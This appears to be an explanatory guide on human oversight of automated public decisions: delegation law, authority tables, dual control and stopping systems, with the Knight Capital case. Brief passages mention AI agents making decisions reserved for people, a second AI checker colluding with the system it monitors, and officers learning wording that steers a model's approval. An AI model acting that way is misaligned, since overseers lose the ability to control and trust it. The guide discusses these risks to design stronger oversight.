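Suppose the city wants a shorter queue and tells reviewers that they may refuse a proposal only with their manager's consent. The system proposes to lower the couple's benefit because their daughter has left. The reviewer finds the letter about the daughter's stay in hospital and asks to refuse. The manager says no, so the reviewer signs. The couple fall behind with their rent, and the only name in the log is the reviewer's.

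One argument for holding her responsible is that a signature means little if everyone who signs can blame someone higher up. People who expect no consequences may also stop checking. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, holds lawyers responsible for their own statements however they produced them, including when they cite cases that an AI system has invented.

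But a lawyer can easily check a citation and leave it out, while the reviewer checked the file and wasn't allowed to leave the mistake out. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. The reviewer controlled whether she read the file and reported the problem, and she did both. The manager had the power to refuse, and the city made the rule that denied the reviewer that power, so the manager and the city should answer for the couple's arrears.

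If she signed without opening the file, however, she is responsible for not reading it, even if the manager would have overruled her. If the letter had never reached the file, she would have had nothing to report, and the question would be who was supposed to put it there.

The city can fix this either by letting her refuse or by recording the manager as the approver in her place. The second option doesn't help the couple at first, but the manager may read requests more carefully once his name is in the log.

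### Who may delegate a public power

A company can usually give a decision right to whomever it likes, but a public office gets its powers from the law, which may also determine who has to use them. English law has three rules on this, and other common-law countries have similar ones.

A body that holds a legal power may not delegate it unless the law allows it to. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to suspend dockers but let the port manager use it. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were void.

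Government departments could not function if this rule applied to every official who acts for a minister. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected that an official, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The court upheld the decision because no minister could personally make every decision the law assigns to ministers. Illingworth explains that under this Carltona principle, the official acts as the minister's "alter ego". The decision is legally the minister's own, so the minister hasn't delegated anything.

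The principle doesn't cover every power. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order to detain him. The court required personal consideration partly because detention without trial is so serious. The principle also doesn't apply to a city's housing office, because an English council needs a statute to pass on its functions. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate to a committee, an officer or another council, but not to an AI system.

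A minister's software could arguably be an alter ego too. The practical reason for the principle, that there are too many decisions for one person, applies to software at least as well as to officials, and the minister would still answer to parliament. However, the principle developed for officials whom the minister can instruct, question and dismiss. The Law Commission points out that AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't bear responsibility themselves. An Australian court has also doubted whether a machine's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to generate a letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt. The majority held that the letter contained no decision to release him, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. The ruling protected the tax office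 from its own mistake at the taxpayer's expense.

Parliament can settle by statute who may make a decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain decisions for the Secretary of State if an official is responsible for its operation. This legal authority does not establish that the computer's decisions are good.

### The rule against fettering discretion

An office might try to avoid the delegation problem by having the software apply fixed rules, since the person who wrote the rules has then made the decision. But this creates a different problem when the law gives the office discretion, because a public body may have a policy on how to use its discretion but may not "fetter" it by refusing to consider exceptions.

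In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the government gave grants for equipment but refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, on the understanding that an authority with such a rule must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Similarly, a threshold in a benefits system is acceptable as a policy only if it allows exceptions for unusual households.

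An office with discretion may therefore be delegating it without authority if its system exercises judgement, or fettering it if the system only follows rules. The simplest protection against fettering is a route to a person who can depart from the rule. A box on the form for requesting a person provides part of that route, but it protects the household only if the reviewer has the right to make an exception.

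Sinclair (2025), in *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, lists Carltona and fettering among five doctrines that automated decisions are likely to engage. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, warns that automation can make decisions too rigid, and that governments may oversimplify a policy so that a machine can apply it. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects judicial review to fill gaps in the regulation of such systems. One case he cites concerned Universal Credit, a British benefit whose software counted two monthly salaries in one assessment period when an employer paid early because of a weekend. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found it irrational that the minister had not corrected this.

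A human signature doesn't necessarily make an automated decision lawful. The Law Commission notes that an error in an AI system's output can also make the decision of the person who relied on it unlawful. The law may soon become clearer, as the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject, and its justice minister has asked for a review, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). For now, an office that wants a system to exercise a legal power should look for a statute that permits this.

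### Rights that may pass down and rights that may not

OMB's M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept the risks of an AI use "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably officials who also answer for the programme's results. But only an agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum precaution for high-impact AI, and this responsibility "shall not be delegated down". The officer must find in writing that the precaution would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must recertify each waiver every year.

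It makes sense for someone close to the work to decide whether to accept a particular risk, because they know best whether it is tolerable. Waivers are better decided by someone further from the work. A waiver removes a protection that exists because people close to the work have deadlines, and a programme manager whose project is late has a reason to want one.

Canada's 2023 directive required more senior approval as a system's stakes rose. Nobody had to approve a Level I or II system before it went into operation. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the most senior official in a department, and Level IV systems needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or anyone else the deputy head named, was responsible for completing the impact assessment. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft limited the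 deputy head's choice to another "senior official".

The deduction for good paperwork also weakens this rule. If the deduction moves the invented office from Level III to Level II, the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

The American rule also has a weakness, because only the chief AI officer can grant or withdraw a waiver. If the post is vacant, the lack of new waivers does no harm, since the precautions stay in force. But nobody lower down can withdraw an old waiver that has become dangerous until the agency designates a new officer. An organisation should therefore limit who can loosen a control but allow others to tighten it. The invented office already does this, since only the head can raise a step's operating state, but a reviewer or the workflow software can lower it.

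### Decisions that AI companies could reserve for people

Pistillo and colleagues ask which decision rights the companies building the most advanced AI should never give to a machine. They use the term "handoff" for how these companies are delegating their research and development to their own AI agents. Handoff has three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Companies have delegated decision-making the least, and senior people still authorise the most important steps. But it is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to reserving for humans. Anthropic, for example, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

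Pistillo and colleagues propose a government standard under which companies would disclose three things. First, companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, which could include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Second, they would explain how they ensure that the people who approve these decisions form their own judgement, for example by measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals these reviewers override. Third, they would describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

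This is a proposal for transparency, so a company could comply by publishing a very short list. Nobody has tried the standard yet. Its third requirement is probably the most useful, because a written limit means little without a record of how often it failed. The housing office could keep the same kind of record for endings that took effect without an officer's agreement.

A list of reserved decisions also has a gap if small decisions can add up to a large one. An agent allowed to start small experiments without approval could use as much computing power in a month as a large run that needs approval. Pistillo and colleagues partly cover this by also asking how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion. As with the housing system that lowers one benefit by €50 five times, the remedy is to limit the total.

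Reserving a decision for people also doesn't give them time to make it. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 warnings would take them 100 weeks to review.

### What makes someone a deputy

A deputy uses a decision right when its holder is unavailable. The office has to name the deputy in advance, and whoever names her needs the authority to do so. A reviewer who asks a colleague to look after her cases while she is on holiday may, like the dock board, be delegating a power she has no authority to delegate.

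The deputy should be as competent as the holder in the matter at hand. Suppose the usual reviewer is right in 96% of cases and her deputy in 90%. The escalation threshold, calculated by the formula, then falls from 0.91 to 0.85 while the deputy is on duty. A proposal with an 88% chance of being right would be worth sending to the usual reviewer but not to her deputy. The office would have to change the threshold whenever the deputy took over, or accept that some escalations make the result worse.

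The deputy's authority should be limited in scope and time. She might be allowed to decide questions about household membership until 14 August, but not to raise the €50 limit or appoint her own deputy. She must also have no conflict of interest. The officer who prepared a proposal is a poor choice to approve it, and so is a finance manager with a savings target, however well they know the regulations.

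Finally, a recorded event has to activate the deputy's authority. In the invented office, that event is an entry in the leave calendar or a request that has gone unanswered for two working days. If the deputy steps in whenever she thinks the holder is away, both may decide the same case.

That can happen even with a good record, as Jarmak shows with an example about software agents. One agent takes over a job from another that is still running and hasn't detected that it lost its authority. Putting the new agent in charge doesn't stop the old one, so each transfer gets a new number, and the system accepts changes to the protected data only with the latest number. In the housing office, a reviewer might return from sick leave, open an old request and lower a benefit that her deputy decided to keep the day before. The payment software should reject the reviewer's decision because the case now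 belongs to the deputy. The deputy's decision still has to pass the usual checks, because the latest number doesn't prove that it is right.

### When two people give 99% cover

Suppose a reviewer is available on 90% of working days, and so is her deputy. If their absences are independent, both are away on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of days, so at least one of them can act on the other 99%. In general, the share of days when both are away is the share when the reviewer is away multiplied by the share of those days when the deputy is also away.

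| When the holder is away, how often is the deputy away too? | Cover | Days without cover, out of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 |
| 10% of the time (independent absences) | 99% | 2.5 |
| 50% of the time | 95% | 12.5 |
| Always | 90% | 25 |

Absences in one office are rarely independent. Parents take leave in the school holidays, colleagues catch the same flu, and a network failure sends everyone home. A leave calendar can keep two people from taking the same week off, which may give better cover than if their absences were independent, but it can't prevent flu or network failures. A deputy in a different building helps more against a network failure than a third colleague in the same room.

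Naming deputies also doesn't replace the working hours lost when a reviewer is away. If the three reviewers deputise for one another and one is away for a week, somebody still has the authority under the table to settle each of her cases. But the office has only 60 hours for reviews instead of 90, enough for 120 cases instead of 180. If 180 cases are escalated that week, the queue grows by 60 households.

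### When neither answers

If the holder and the deputy each fail to answer within two working days, the case goes to the head. She may be away too, so the chain has to end in a default that doesn't depend on anyone answering. In the invented office, the last authorised payment continues, the household receives a letter explaining the delay, and the case appears in the head's monthly report to the city council. This default is worse for a household whose rent has gone up by €120, because it loses that amount every month while it waits. The head could set a one-day deadline for such cases.

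The AI system should not decide a case just because everyone has failed to answer. The case went to a person because the system had no authority to settle it or was too likely to be wrong. That reason still applies when reviewers are absent, even though the system is always available and a proposal with an 85% chance of being right may seem better than no decision.

A second AI system could share the first one's blind spots or collude with it, as Pistillo and colleagues warn about AI monitors. A system can still do useful work during an absence, such as asking the household for a missing document. If the head believes the system can safely settle some of these cases, she should test it and give it written limits that apply every week, whoever is on leave.

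### The housing office's authority table

The table shows job titles, and the office's own copy has a name beside each. The deputy head is another invented official.

| Question | Who settles it | Limits | Who advises | Deputy | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the system continue benefits and make small changes by itself? | The head, in a written rule | Unchanged files; changes of up to €50 a month if nobody joins or leaves the household | Reviewers, using the weekly audit | None | The rule expires on its review date; changes then need human approval |
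| Should a benefit change by more than €50 a month? | A reviewer | One household at a time, after reading the file | The AI system | Another reviewer | The payment stays as it was; the case goes to the head |
| Who belongs to the household? | The reviewer for household questions | May ask for proof; may not treat silence as proof | The officer who knows the household | A reviewer with equal experience of these questions | The payment stays as it was; the case goes to the head |
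| Should a benefit end? | An officer with this right | Only after reading the file; never while another question is open | The AI system | An officer with the same right who did not prepare the case | The benefit continues; the case escalates |
| Which of two conflicting rules of equal rank applies? | The head | The answer also applies to later cases | The city's lawyer | The deputy head | Affected cases stay suspended |
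| Should the system get more authority? | The head | One type of decision at a time, within the impact class | Reviewers and the operator | None | The step keeps its present state |
| Should it get less? | The head, a reviewer or the workflow software | Takes effect at once | Anyone | Not needed; each can act alone | The workflow software can still act |
| May a new system go into service? | The city council | After tests on past cases | The head and an independent reviewer | None | The new system stays off |

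The operator holds none of the decision rights in this table, although he could probably carry out all of the decisions with his login. The right to halt the system needs no deputy because any officer may use it. Three other rights also have no deputy. If one of those decisions has to wait, the system either gets no new authority or loses some it had.

The head can test the table by picking a Friday in August and checking it against the leave calendar to see who could have settled a question about household membership at 4 p.m. that day. If the answer is someone who left the office in June, the table is out of date.

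## When two people must agree

Under the authority table, one officer can end a household's benefit. For a few decisions, the head of the invented housing-benefit office may want a second officer to agree first. With this rule, known as dual control, an action takes effect only if two authorised people agree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of *dual authorization* also requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A signature from a colleague who can't judge a benefit file would therefore not count.

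### What happens if the second person says no?

This question separates dual control from four arrangements that people confuse with it.

| Arrangement | What the second person does | When | If she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual control | Decides the same question as the first | Before the action | Nothing takes effect |
| Separation of duties | Does a different part of the work | Before or after | She can report a problem, but nobody has asked her to decide the question |
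| Maker-checker | Authorises or refuses what the first prepared | Before the action | Nothing takes effect |
| Second opinion | Advises the first | Before the action | The first can go ahead anyway |
| Appeal | Decides again because the affected person asks | After the action | Her decision replaces the first |

In *Internal Routine and Controls*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, gives a typical example of separation of duties. The same loan officer should not do more than one of three tasks: making a loan, paying it out and accepting the repayments. Three people then handle the loan, but only one decides whether the customer should get it.

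Maker-checker is closer to dual control, since the checker can block the action. But the maker only proposes the action, and the checker starts from a finished proposal. The invented office already works this way when the system prepares an ending and an officer approves it. Banks also call maker-checker the "four-eyes principle". A supplier might use that term for the office's arrangement, even though only one person has looked at the file.

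The terms overlap. NIST also reproduces a definition that treats the two-person rule as a form of separation of duties that software enforces when someone acts, rather than through fixed roles. The FDIC uses "dual control" for joint custody of things like vaults, where two employees each hold one key. An office that writes "dual control applies" in its rules should therefore also state what each person decides.

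### Missile crews and bank payments

When a crew of two receives an order to launch an American Minuteman missile, both officers compare the order's code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each also has a launch key, and the two keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both keys. A second crew in another control centre must do the same.

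All this establishes that the order is authentic. The crew does not consider whether the launch is a good idea, and the president can order one without anybody's agreement. The procedure therefore guards mainly against misuse, such as a launch by one officer acting alone. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapons, accordingly puts its two-person concept in the chapter on tampering. The concept also covers mistakes, since each team member must be able to detect an "incorrect act" promptly, but it emphasizes the opportunity to tamper. Staff must report a violation if a lone person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened to it.

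Bank payments need protection against both misuse and error. Payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, can be for almost a billion dollars and are irrevocable once they settle, according to the FDIC's examiner guide *Wire Transfers* (2025). The bank may lose the same amount whether an employee steals it or types an extra zero. Examiners check whether different people set up access, enter payments and approve them. If a bank has too few staff for that, examiners look for substitutes such as dual approvals. An earlier edition, the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), says that involving a second person makes fraud less likely and that her work serves as proof that the first person's is accurate.

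The second person can guard against fraud by watching the first, provided that they don't collude, but to catch errors she has to form her own view. Two honest officers who discuss every file are good protection against theft but may talk each other into the same misreading of a payslip.

### The EU's rule for biometric identification

The EU's AI Act has one two-person requirement, in Article 14(5), which applies to remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. These systems compare people's faces or other physical features with a database to identify them, typically without their active involvement. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone, is not covered.

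The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a football stadium's cameras match a visitor with a photograph of a banned fan. Two members of staff must each compare the faces before anyone turns him away. If either concludes that he is not the banned fan, he may go in.

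Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exemption could be reasonable at a busy border crossing, but it can also remove the second check in areas where a wrong match may lead to an arrest or a deportation.

*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the requirement. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. But two log entries don't show that the second person reached her own conclusion, and neither the article nor the recital requires anyone to hide the first verdict from her.

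Article 14(5) will apply from December 2027, along with the other duties for uses listed in Annex III. It does not cover systems that assess benefits, so the head of the housing office has to decide herself where requiring two people to agree is worthwhile.

### How many errors a second officer catches

Suppose the office has improved its approval form, and each officer now misses 10% of wrongly proposed endings. Of 100 wrong proposals, ten get past the first officer. If the second officer's mistakes are independent of the first's, she misses one of those ten, so the pair misses

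0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose she can see that the first officer agreed to the ending, and this reassures her so much that she misses 60% of what the first officer missed. The pair then misses

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%

Both arrangements take the same amount of staff time, but the second lets through six times as many wrongful endings.

The second number in each calculation is the share of the *first officer's* misses that the second officer also misses. To measure it, the office has to send files with deliberate errors through both officers and look only at those the first one got wrong. Testing the second officer alone isn't enough. If the first officer misses 10% of the errors, 100 test files yield about ten usable cases, too few for a precise estimate.

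In the earlier example, about 68 of the 1,000 endings that the system proposed in a year were wrong. One officer with a 10% miss rate would let through about seven of them. Adding a second officer would reduce that to fewer than one if the two judge independently, but only to about four if the second sees the first's verdict. At €25 each, 1,000 second reviews cost €25,000 a year, or about €4,100 for each wrongful ending they prevent if the officers are independent and €9,200 if they are not. Either amount may be worth paying to keep a family in its home, but hiding the first verdict from the second officer costs almost nothing and more than doubles the number of wrongful endings that the second review prevents.

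Dual control also blocks some justified actions. If each officer wrongly refuses to end 1% of the benefits that should end, two officers deciding independently will block about 2%, because either can refuse. The city then keeps paying a few households that no longer qualify. If two officers had to agree to *grant* a benefit, the same error rate would instead deny benefits to about 2% of the households that do qualify. Dual control therefore suits actions that do more harm when taken wrongly than when wrongly blocked.

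The calculation assumes that each officer is as careful as she would be alone. If relying on each other raises each officer's miss rate to 32%, the pair misses about 10% even when their errors are independent, which is no better than one careful officer.

### What happens in hospitals

Hospitals provide field evidence on two-person checks because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. No study measured harm to patients. Nurses carried out the required checks for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study.

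The good-quality study without a significant result was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient. The researchers planted a wrong dose, which was missed by 67% of the pairs who had to double-check and 91% of those who did not have to. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance. The groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rules require.

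Koyama and colleagues found only three studies that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In a primed check, the first nurse gives information that may influence the second nurse, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, isn't it?"

A later study at a children's hospital in Sydney shows why the distinction matters. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses.

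| What the nurses did when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The error rates were almost identical, at 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These figures include many minor departures from hospital rules. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the true effect could have been anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

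The hospital's policy explained independent checking step by step and included a flow chart, so unclear rules are an unlikely explanation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found more practical causes: interruptions from patients and colleagues, no free second nurse, crowded medication rooms, and checks that seemed unnecessary. Reminders, training and barcode systems improved adherence in some hospitals, but few studies evaluated them well.

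The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The Sydney results include only 36 independent checks, too few to test that recommendation, but they show that hospital staff can double-check thousands of doses and hardly ever do so independently.

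Keeping the second check independent is easier in a housing office than on a hospital ward. Housing officers work at separate screens, so the software can hide the first officer's decision from the second. A nurse has to find a colleague, who usually hears about the drug on the way to the bedside.

### When to require a second person

The Sydney hospital made double-checks optional for 1,577 lower-risk doses, and nurses asked for them on 416. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with these checks and 37 without, a statistically significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for them more often, perhaps because they were unsure. Because nurses decided when to ask, the checks may not have caused the whole difference. The result still fits the recommendation by Zhao and colleagues that hospitals target double-checks at riskier situations.

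An Italian survey of 89 neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to contradict this. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checking did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything. If limiting the checks caused the errors, having none should have been at least as bad. The units also reported their own errors, and those with more dangerous drugs or a more honest reporting culture would report more.

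Dual control is justified if an action is irreversible, would do severe harm if it were a mistake, could be exploited for profit, or overrides a safeguard. There is less reason to require it if the action has low impact, or is so urgent that waiting would do more harm than a mistake. The head might apply these criteria as follows.

| Action | Main consideration | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| End a benefit that the household wants to keep | Severe, hard to undo | Two officers |
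| End a benefit because the household asked | Low risk once an officer has confirmed the request | One officer |
| Send the rent to a new bank account | Open to fraud | Two officers |
| Raise the €50 limit on automatic changes | Overrides a safeguard | The head and the city's auditor |
| Change a benefit by €5 | Low impact | Nobody, if the change is within the written limits |
| Resume a payment that stopped by mistake | Urgent | One officer |

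The new bank account is easy to overlook because the benefit amount stays the same, so an officer could divert the rent to a friend's account for months. The head's deputy would be a poor second approver for the €50 limit, because he might hesitate to refuse his superior.

Dual control also requires two people to be available at the same time. If two officers are each available on 90% of days and their absences are independent, both are available on only 81% of days. The office therefore needs a larger pool of authorised officers, or decisions will queue until two are available.

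### Hiding the first verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the first officer decides, then passes the file to the second only if she wants to end the benefit. But the second officer can then guess the first verdict because the file has arrived, even if the screen doesn't show that verdict.

The office can avoid this by sending every proposed ending to both officers at once. In the earlier example, officers overrode only 5% of these proposals, so this adds about 50 to the roughly 950 second reviews that the office would need anyway. As with a single approval, each officer records her own outcome before she sees the system's proposal or her colleague's answer. The same queue should include a few files in which the system proposed no ending. Otherwise, both officers will know what it proposed before they open the file.

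The software should choose the pair at random and change it often. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces a US government security control, recommends rotation to make collusion harder. Rotation also helps prevent errors, since two people who always work together may adopt the same habits. The payment software then ends the benefit only if the same outcome has been recorded under two different logins.

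If the officers disagree, the benefit continues. If managers add a third officer to break ties, the rule changes from agreement to majority vote. Suppose three officers each independently miss 10% of wrong proposals. The first two both miss the error in 1% of cases. In another 18%, only one of them catches it, and the third officer misses it in a tenth of those, which adds 1.8%. The share of wrong proposals that take effect rises from 1% to 2.8%.

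A better rule is for the two officers to compare the documents they relied on. Either may change her answer if she overlooked something, and both original answers stay on record. If they still disagree about a fact, they ask the household for evidence. If they disagree about what a regulation means, they refer the question to the head. Nobody may send the same file to a new pair without new evidence, because anyone who tries enough pairs will eventually find two who agree.

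### Emergency access

Suppose a landlord has closed his old account, the rent has bounced, and he will start eviction proceedings on Monday. It is 4 p.m. on Friday, and only one officer authorised to change payment details is at work. Strict dual control would hold up the payment and harm the household it is meant to protect.

Even the U.S. Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons allow a departure from the two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon. Staff must report the departure afterwards, and exercises do not count as emergencies. For banks, the FDIC lets technical staff correct data errors themselves if the processing would otherwise be late. Where possible, someone should authorise the correction in advance, and authorised staff should review every correction as soon as practical, including those approved beforehand.

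The housing office can define emergency access just as narrowly. The lone officer may make one payment of at most a month's rent after calling the landlord on a number already in the file. She can't change the account for later payments, which limits the loss if the request is fraudulent. Fraudsters often create urgency, which is easy to do on a Friday afternoon. The software notifies the head immediately, the access expires the same evening, and another officer reviews the payment on the next working day.

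The operator who grants access to the software should not manage the log of its use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes the same division between people who administer access and those who administer audits. The head should also count how often officers use emergency access, because using it every Friday would mean the office has a staffing problem.

Emergency access should never allow an officer to end a benefit alone, because the household can safely keep its payment until Monday. Hurrying a second officer through the file would formally satisfy dual control but add little protection. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could still have caught 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but didn't recognise it as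 wrong.

### Can an AI system be the second checker?

Software can't replace the second person in biometric identification, because Article 14(5) requires two natural persons. For other uses, an office could argue that software is cheaper than a second officer, never gets tired and doesn't defer to a senior colleague. The last advantage is real, since junior nurses sometimes hesitate to correct senior ones and a junior officer might do the same.

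But the second checker is useful only if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose the system counts a month's overtime as regular pay and proposes to end a benefit, and the officer misses the mistake. If the same model then checks her decision, it will probably make the same mistake again. If it repeats all its mistakes, the officer and the model together miss the same 10% that she misses alone. A model from another supplier might do better, but the research on correlated errors found that different models often make the same mistakes.

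Two human officers can have this problem too if both read the same incomplete file. Suppose that in 5% of wrongly proposed endings, the decisive letter never reached the file, so nobody can detect the error. To miss 10% overall, each officer must miss about 5.3% of the other wrong proposals. If their mistakes on those are independent, the pair misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

That is five times the 1% in the original calculation, even though neither officer has seen the other's verdict. A third officer would lower the figure only to about 5.0%. The office would gain more by having one of the two officers phone the household, because the call could reveal the missing letter.

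Using a model as one of the two approvers also creates opportunities for misuse. Whoever configures the model controls its answer and could be bribed to change it. An operator who configures the model and can log in as an officer could give both approvals. An officer might learn which wording in a case note leads the model to approve.

An AI system can still be useful as an additional check that can delay an ending but not approve one. If it finds a conflict in the file, the workflow suspends the ending and, once both officers have recorded their own answers, shows them the relevant documents. If it finds no conflict, two people must still agree to the ending.

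## Stopping the system and restarting it

At 4 p.m. on Friday, an officer in the invented housing-benefit office notices that dozens of households will receive exactly €50 less on Monday. The system may make changes of up to €50 by itself, so no second officer will catch a mistake. Escalating one case won't stop the system from processing the others, so the officer has to stop the system and decide how much of it to stop.

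### Four scopes

| Scope | Example in the invented office | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The payment software blocks a cut of €60 | The rest of that household's review |
| One case | An officer halts a review because the file contains another family's papers | All other reviews |
| One function | An officer halts every reduction | Summaries, proposals and increases |
| The whole system | An officer cuts the system off from files and payments | Work by hand and payments that people have already authorised |

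On Friday afternoon nobody knows how far the fault extends, so the officer should halt all reductions, not just those of €50. This disrupts more than a narrow stop would, but somebody can narrow it once the cause is clear. Australia's employment department also stopped a single function when it paused reductions and cancellations of income support.

A household waits whether its case is stopped or escalated. An escalated case moves on once someone answers a question about the household, such as whether the daughter still lives there. After a stop, however, someone has to find out whether the work itself is reliable, and deciding one household's case doesn't establish that.

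Stopping the system also does not undo what it has already done. That requires a rollback. If the officer halts all reductions at 4 p.m., the earlier ones are still in Monday's payment file, and somebody has to take them out. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise lists the ability to reverse an output separately from the ability to interrupt the system.

### Is stopping always safe?

Stopping a system can harm the people who depend on it. The advice "if in doubt, switch it off" is therefore safe only when all the danger comes from what the system does. In the invented office, halting all processing would also halt the monthly transfers, and every household would miss its rent on Monday, which is far worse than losing €50.

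A safe state is the condition in which a halted process does the least harm until someone decides what to do. For the office, this means continuing payments at the amounts set before the suspicious changes and blocking new reductions and endings. The payment software must therefore store the earlier amounts. The safe state still does some harm because increases are delayed and debts build up. This harm is small after two days but may not be after three months, so the head needs to review the safe state at fixed intervals.

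An abrupt halt can be much more dangerous in medicine. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, illustrates its guide to human oversight with a smart insulin pump that proposes doses for a doctor to confirm one by one. Suppose instead that the pump adjusted the dose continuously by itself. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so a patient whose pump stopped without her noticing could become dangerously ill within hours. A better safe state would be to switch off the AI and deliver a steady dose that her doctor had set in advance. But if the pump were delivering far too much insulin, it would have to stop delivery at once, because an overdose can kill sooner than a lack of insulin. The safe state therefore depends on the fault as well as the process.

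Software designers often prefer systems that "fail closed". In Tallam's architecture for AI agents, for instance, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. This is a good default for decisions to lower a benefit. If the office also applied it to the monthly transfers, a network fault in one control could stop everybody's rent money from going out.

A stop can also interrupt the system halfway through a job. If the system halts after lowering a payment but before sending the letter, the household loses money without an explanation. The office can avoid this by keeping the payment change and the letter in draft until the software can release them together.

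### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order with the firm, explains how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was ordinary automation, not AI. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

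In July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

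The order lists several missing controls. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

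Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", which could have served as a warning. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight's senior staff noticed the large positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and the technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Most of the 45 minutes passed while they looked for the cause and the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, without stopping trading first. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused setting and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

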